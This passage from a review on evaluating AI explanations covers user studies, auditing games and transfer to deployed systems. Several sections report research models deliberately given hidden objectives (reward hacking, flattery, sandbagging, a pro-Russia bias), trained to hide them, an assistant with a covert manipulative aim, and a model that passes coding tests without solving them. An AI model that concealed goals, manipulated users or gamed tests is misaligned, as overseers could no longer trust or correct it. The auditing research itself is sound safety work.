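| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

When people explained how the reveal had changed their opinion, those without warnings more often described it as new information, while those with warnings more often said it confirmed a suspicion. Even after the reveal, people without warnings rated the advice as less biased than people with warnings had rated it before the reveal. Seeing the tactics pointed out in the replies may have been more convincing than reading about the aim at the end. But the warnings also told people that the assistant was manipulative, and some people may simply have repeated this in their ratings.

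The ratings cannot show whether people without warnings suspected anything before the reveal. Their average bias rating of 4.30 is slightly above the middle of the scale, but people might rate an honest assistant the same way. A third group using an assistant with no hidden aim would have provided a comparison.

The assistant had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply, and the program took the labels for its warnings from that plan, so nobody had to detect manipulation in the text. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies by reading them, they agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). A language model's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). So a participant who cannot say which replies were manipulative may still have read them carefully.

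### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators examine a model without knowing what its makers planted. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four teams of people. The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, meaning getting high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to reward. Its makers had also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found it. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 20% to 99%.

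Success also depends on the fault and on what investigators can examine. In another game that year, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access (seeing only a model's inputs and outputs) was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Games with human investigators are hard to repeat because skilled investigators are scarce and cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

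The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. It could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, so the success rate is little guide to how often it raised false alarms. An investigator that always guessed common faults such as flattery would sometimes succeed without learning anything about the model. Some of the guesses judged wrong may also have been true of the model, because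 the researchers had not removed the quirks that the original model already had.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and protected the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. A tool that works on one group may therefore fail on another, even when the planted behaviour is the same.

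### Good tools that do not help

To develop their tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check did not always help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One tool let the investigator give the model raw text to continue outside the chat format, which can reveal things the model hides in conversation. The investigator never used this tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, and having it did not improve the success rate. When a second language model wrote many varied texts and ran them all automatically, the success rate rose to 58.0%, the best result for any tool.

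Other tools distracted the investigator. One supplied summaries of conversations in which a program called Petri had tested the model for misconduct. With these summaries, the investigator more often noticed models that deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries), but less often noticed models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). It also asked the model only about a third as many questions of its own, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

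Finally, the investigator could have the right evidence and fail to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can label, showed patterns related to competitive programming. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check for cheating.

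People using explanations may have the same three problems, but the problems need different remedies. Someone who never opens an explanation might need a better interface, while someone who misreads one might need a clearer explanation. An experimenter can tell these problems apart by recording which explanations people open and what they test next.

### Models trained on a known rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted rules exact enough to check every prediction. The researchers trained 720 versions of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten features. Each version learned a random decision tree that used one to four of the features. The researchers kept a version only if it followed its tree in more than 95% of test cases. They do not claim that the models represent the rule internally as a tree.

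A third of the versions also learned to give correct reasons for their decisions. Another third learned to give wrong reasons, which named only features that the tree did not use, and the rest learned to give none. This made it possible to test whether a tool that looks inside a model adds anything to the model's own explanations.

One language model saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra information, and wrote a rule. A second model used that rule to predict 90 more decisions. The table shows how many of its predictions were right.

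| Extra information | Model trained to give no reasons | Correct reasons | Wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching uses the network's internal calculations to estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. It helped more than any other addition except correct reasons from the model, which helped slightly more. Wrong reasons seem to have done little harm on average, and the drop from 75.0% to 73.1% could be due to chance.

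Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the ten decisions, the model's own reasons and the new case already give. If the tool only repeats the reasons the model would have given, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the best possible accuracy. If I is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information), the tool can raise that accuracy by at most ten percentage points. A study that never asks the model for its reasons may therefore credit a tool with information that asking would have provided.

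*Pando* also shows that a tool can do well on one measure and add little on another. The researchers scored each written rule from 0 to 100 for how well the features it named matched those in the tree. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised this score by 16.8 points but prediction accuracy by only 4.7. With trees that used four features, the gains were 22.7 and 3.6 points. Such a tree has 16 end points, and ten decisions can reach at most ten of them, so even an investigator who knows the right features must guess what happens at the others.

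### Curing an organism without finding its fault

An AI investigator can also repair a system without understanding it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three visible traits. The researchers planted one fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The models could raise, lower or block any gene and see how the traits changed. They had to name the fault before proposing a treatment.

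All seven models restored organisms to health more often than they found the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 11 and Sonnet only seven. A treatment can correct the traits by changing a gene that the faulty one affects, which leaves the fault in place. A score based only on repair, like the one planned for EvalXRL, would give both models full marks.

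Because the researchers knew every rule, they could simulate every possible fault and experiment. In 53 of the 60 organisms they built, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. They looked at the 43 organisms in which an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival that initially seemed just as likely. The language models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of the sessions with these organisms, but they named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they did so. The models had somewhat less evidence than the 91% suggests, since an experiment that rules out one rival may leave others.

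In one session, a language model ran three tests of its hypothesis that a gene called G008 was the fault. All three results favoured the true fault over G008. The model ran 14 more experiments, still named G008 as the fault, and then cured the organism.

To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven language models the same records of past experiments. When the records came with two possible faults and the result each would produce in every experiment, the models chose the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out those results themselves, they chose the right fault 51% to 74% of the time. Their main difficulty was therefore a form of forward simulation, predicting what the organism would do if a particular explanation were true.

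### Fluent explanations of wrong actions

Language models can also explain other systems. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built a program that estimated electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation to match. The researchers could always see its current estimate. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini each wrote a one-sentence explanation of every action the program took.

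The researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings in ten hours of data, which made the program's estimate wrong by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from this period mentioned anything that looked wrong. A typical one described the increase in generation as a routine response to rising demand.

These explanations may still have been correct in the sense used for the heatmaps, since the false readings did drive the program's actions. But they included no warning that the readings were false. The language models had little chance to give one, because they saw only one hour at a time and were instructed to focus on practical effects, "not the math". The false readings were also only about one and a half times the program's usual error. Raval and colleagues did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected them.

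A second test used 20 cases per language model, chosen because the program had moved generation in the wrong direction. The models justified the action in 80% to 95% of these cases. But the researchers had asked why the program chose the action, which implies that there was a good reason. Asking whether the action fitted the data would have been a fairer test of whether the models could recognise a mistake. Two of the three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

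### Whether AI can stand in for participants

AI investigators are quick to recruit and easy to retest, so researchers might want to use them instead of people. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests using language models as proxies for humans "whenever appropriate", because people differ so much and change as they interact with a system. To decide when this is appropriate, researchers need to give people and language models the same task and compare the results.

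None of the AI experiments in this section did that with ordinary participants. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) used language models to test how easy other models were to interpret, and says it is unclear how well such tests measure what humans would understand. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues came closer with expert investigators by giving AI agents the same model that Marks and colleagues had given to their four teams, but four teams are too few for a precise comparison.

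*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI investigator's findings with published human research. The investigator, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran experiments on parts of small language models and described what each part did. Its descriptions often matched those of human experts on six tasks, though not consistently. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own did about as well.

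Agreement with the experts was an unreliable measure, partly because the experts could be wrong. One paper had described a component as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages, it attended most to the previous token (a word or part of a word) in only 42% of cases. The AI investigator also seemed to have memorised the published answer to at least one task, and could guess others from superficial clues.

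Memorisation would be a problem in many known-rule studies too. A language model that does the 2-4-6 task has almost certainly met descriptions of Wason's experiment in its training data, so its answers would be weak evidence of how people look for a rule. Newly invented rules avoid this problem, but the answers would still lack the variety of a human sample, because running one model 16 times is more like testing one person 16 times than testing 16 people.

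AI investigators make some of the same mistakes as people. Those in the organism experiment, like the children who tested BigTrak, often ran informative tests but drew the wrong conclusion. But to stand in for people in an experiment, a model must also respond as they do to whatever the experimenter changes. In the heatmap experiment, people predicted less accurately when the highlighting was very inaccurate. A language model that received the same lines as lists of numbers might find every peak and score 100% whatever the heatmaps highlighted. An experimenter who relied on it would wrongly conclude that inaccurate heatmaps don't make people's predictions worse.

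AI investigators are still useful for trying out a study before recruiting anyone, such as by checking that its rule can be learned from the cases shown. They are also the right participants when the tool is meant for AI investigators. Before using them in place of people, a researcher could run a few of the planned conditions with both. If the same explanations help both groups and lead them to the same wrong rules, the AI results for the remaining conditions would be some evidence of what people will do.

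## Whether the findings carry over to AI systems in use

Even in studies with human participants, how people behave with a parcel sorter may be a poor guide to how they would deal with a medical AI or a self-driving car. Most known-rule systems are small and follow rules that people can put into words. Participants usually spend little time with them, and their answers have few consequences. Any of these differences could change the results.

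A participant can see all eight types of parcel in one session, but users of a self-driving car see at most a tiny fraction of the situations it can meet, so they have to generalise much further. The sorter's fault also has a complete description, "small red parcels go to lane A". A large network may have no description that is both short and accurate, so even someone with the best possible understanding of it might be unable to write down a rule.

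Many of the experiments lasted less than an hour, while a doctor may use the same program for years. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some health professionals need a long time to understand a model. But time does not guarantee understanding, as the care-centre staff showed in their five weeks with a patrol robot.

Marvin's users lost 16 cents when they accepted bad advice, while a doctor who does so can harm a patient. The higher stakes might make doctors check the advice more carefully than paid volunteers do, or make them more reluctant to overrule the AI.

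The usual reply is that a controlled study can isolate a cause. The heatmap experiment changed only where the highlighting fell, which would be hard to arrange in a working hospital. And if an explanation fails on a simple system, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a more complex one.

Users in the real setting know the material, which may make it easier in one way, so it may not be harder in every way that matters, as the second part of this reply assumes. People in the heatmap experiment looked at abstract lines, whereas a radiologist knows what a lung looks like and may notice that the highlighting is in the wrong place. If there is a threshold in explanation correctness, it could be different for radiologists.

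### Experts and familiar material

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians could recover from an AI's mistakes. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician was meant to see three predictions from standard AI models and three from systematically biased ones. About half the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-rays. Without any AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate.

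| AI model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased models by about two points, which could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations visibly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians did not make good use of this clue, despite their expertise and familiarity with the material. However, they saw only three biased predictions, so they had few chances to learn the pattern.

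Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found more evidence that expertise protects people from being misled by AI errors. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to name a wider range of skin diseases. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but the public's fell by 14.6 points if they saw only the AI's prediction and by 21.1 points if a language model explained it.

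But without AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the AI was wrong. A student who ignored the AI but did not know the disease would also fit that definition, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in medical knowledge.

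Experts may resist bad advice and still gain little from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps could be due to chance.

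### A self-driving car on a private track

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a trained system in a real car. The system scores 146 possible paths by how closely each resembles human driving, which it learned from 80 hours of examples. The researchers replaced its last layer with one that estimates the probability of named concepts, such as "Close to cyclist". In this design, called CW-Net, a new final layer scores the paths from those concepts alone. A screen showed the concepts' probabilities to the safety driver, who could take over.

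Three surprising, unplanned events happened on a private track. In one, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed "Close to another vehicle". The driver moved the car away from parked cars, the probability fell, and the car drove on.

In another case, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the screen showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. The team removed the cone and the car stopped in the same place again. This test is a good model for checking explanations of a trained system, because it ruled out the cone without anyone needing to know the system's full rule. It did not reveal what the system had mistaken for a vehicle.

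In the third event, which involved a cyclist, the car always stopped safely, yet the probability of "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planning system received no information about cyclists and that a backup braking system had been stopping the car. Someone who judged only by the car's behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the planner could respond to cyclists.

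The track sessions had no comparison group. For the pick-up zone, the researchers also used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concepts were computed alongside the decision but did not determine it, so the display was weaker evidence of what caused the decision.

### Replays for larger groups

Kenny and colleagues then showed video replays of the three events to nine drivers and engineers from Motional, the company that tested the car, and to 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed. They answered again after seeing the explanations.

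Beliefs about the reason improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others. An improvement could be a switch to the right answer, more confidence in it, or less confidence in the wrong one. Everyone saw the explanations on the second viewing, so some of the change may have come from seeing the events again.

The explanations also nearly gave away the right reason. In an earlier version of the paper, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), the researchers avoided asking people whether they agreed with the correct account because they considered the question too leading.

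The predictions are better evidence. People whose choice of reason improved also tended to make better predictions, a statistically significant link in both groups. Kenny and colleagues conclude that prediction can replace a direct measure of someone's mental model. Their results support this when the prediction follows closely from the reason. For example, someone who knows that the car is not reacting to the cone can work out that removing the cone will make no difference. The results do not show that prediction accuracy would also indicate how quickly a driver takes over in an emergency. In the chatbot experiments, prediction and control were only weakly related, although those tests were short.

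For the last study, the researchers recorded CW-Net's readings on public roads in Las Vegas. They recruited 100 people online and analysed answers from 99, of whom 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw only the car's speed and steering. Everyone watched six surprising events and six ordinary ones. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a positive number means the group that saw the concepts did better.

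| Question | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| What were the AI's inputs? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why did the car behave that way? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The largest benefit was on the question about inputs, whose answer the concept display came closest to showing directly. The benefit for predictions was smaller but more informative (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.01).

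None of the differences for ordinary events was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. On its own, however, a difference of −0.51 between groups of this size would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the concepts may have made ordinary driving harder to understand.

For safety, a human drove the car on public roads while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers chose surprising clips in which the human's driving resembled what the AI had done on the track. Participants were therefore explaining behaviour the AI had not produced, which weakens the ground truth for the question about why the car behaved as it did.

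The concepts were often wrong. In tests on recorded driving, their average precision was 23%, so most detections were false alarms. Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors can be useful because they show what the system has misunderstood, as with the imaginary stopped vehicle.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

A person who can predict what an AI will do may still use it badly. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared prediction with decision-making. Participants saw 24 photographs of food, and a simulated AI judged whether each plate's fat content was above a given level. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

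In one experiment, the researchers told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the plates, and 65 of those people saw the AI's recommendations and both kinds of explanation.

| Result | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed examples | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
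| Accuracy when the AI erred, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Neither explanation led to more accurate answers in the prediction test, but when people made their own decisions, examples helped them overrule bad advice more than lists of ingredients did. Ratings did not show this advantage either, since the people making decisions preferred the AI that listed ingredients and trusted it more.

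Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation in a prediction test but can ignore it when making a decision. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions, and eight preferred the examples, as people in the prediction test had. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, though 11 people are too few to be sure. Results from experiments that ask participants to justify every answer may therefore not apply to people working silently.

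The decisions were still about photographs, and the sessions lasted about ten minutes. The experiment shows that results can change with the question, even without moving the study to a workplace.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a study closer to real work, in which three professional analysts reviewed past transactions from an online retailer for fraud. An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts, had concluded that explanations improved accuracy. In that earlier study, half of the transactions were fraudulent and every mistake counted equally.

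Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also measured the money lost, counting a missed fraud as three times the transaction's value and a blocked honest purchase as 0.8 times its value.

| What analysts saw with the transaction | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| AI's risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
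| Score and real explanations (three tools) | 9.7% to 11.6% | 58 to 67 seconds |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |

The real explanations did not reliably change the losses, but they slowed the analysts down overall and made them feel more confident. The researchers changed several parts of the earlier design at once, so nobody can tell which change removed the benefit. The study also had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so it could have missed a small benefit.

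### Checking transfer in three steps

An experimenter can check whether a finding carries over by taking the same measure on a system with known rules, a trained system with a planted fault, and a deployed system. For parcel sorting, these could be the sorter with written rules, the network trained with its size sensor off, and a sorter working in a real depot.

| System | What the experimenter can score | What remains uncertain |
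|---|---|---|
| Known-rule system | Predictions, decisions, the stated rule and the correctness of supplied explanations | What a participant meant by a vague answer |
| Trained system with a planted fault | Predictions, decisions and the named cause of the planted fault | Claims about anything else the system learned |
| Deployed system | Predictions, decisions and their costs, and claims that a change of input can test | Whether a full account of the system is right |

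Researchers can use prediction tasks at every step. The questions should include altered cases, such as what would happen if a large red parcel were blue. Participants should also decide whether to accept the system's answer or check it, since Buçinca and colleagues found that prediction tasks alone can fail to reveal a difference that matters in use.

Each step needs the same comparison groups, including one without explanations, so that the experimenter can compare how much explanations help across the three systems. Raw scores are not comparable, because one system may be easier to predict than another.

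It also helps to change as little as possible between steps. If students test the known-rule sorter and depot workers test the deployed one, a difference in results could come from the people or from the system. Having depot workers do all three steps avoids this problem. If explanations help them with the first two systems but not the third, the reasons might include time pressure, higher stakes and the greater variety of real parcels.

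An explanation that fails at the first step may still be worth testing with experts on familiar material, for the reason given in the radiologist example. At the second step, experimenters can plant faults in language models too, as they do in auditing games. At the third step, they can use recordings if live mistakes would be dangerous, but the AI should have been in control during the recording. The owner may update a deployed system during the study, so the experimenter should note which version each participant saw and score their predictions against it.
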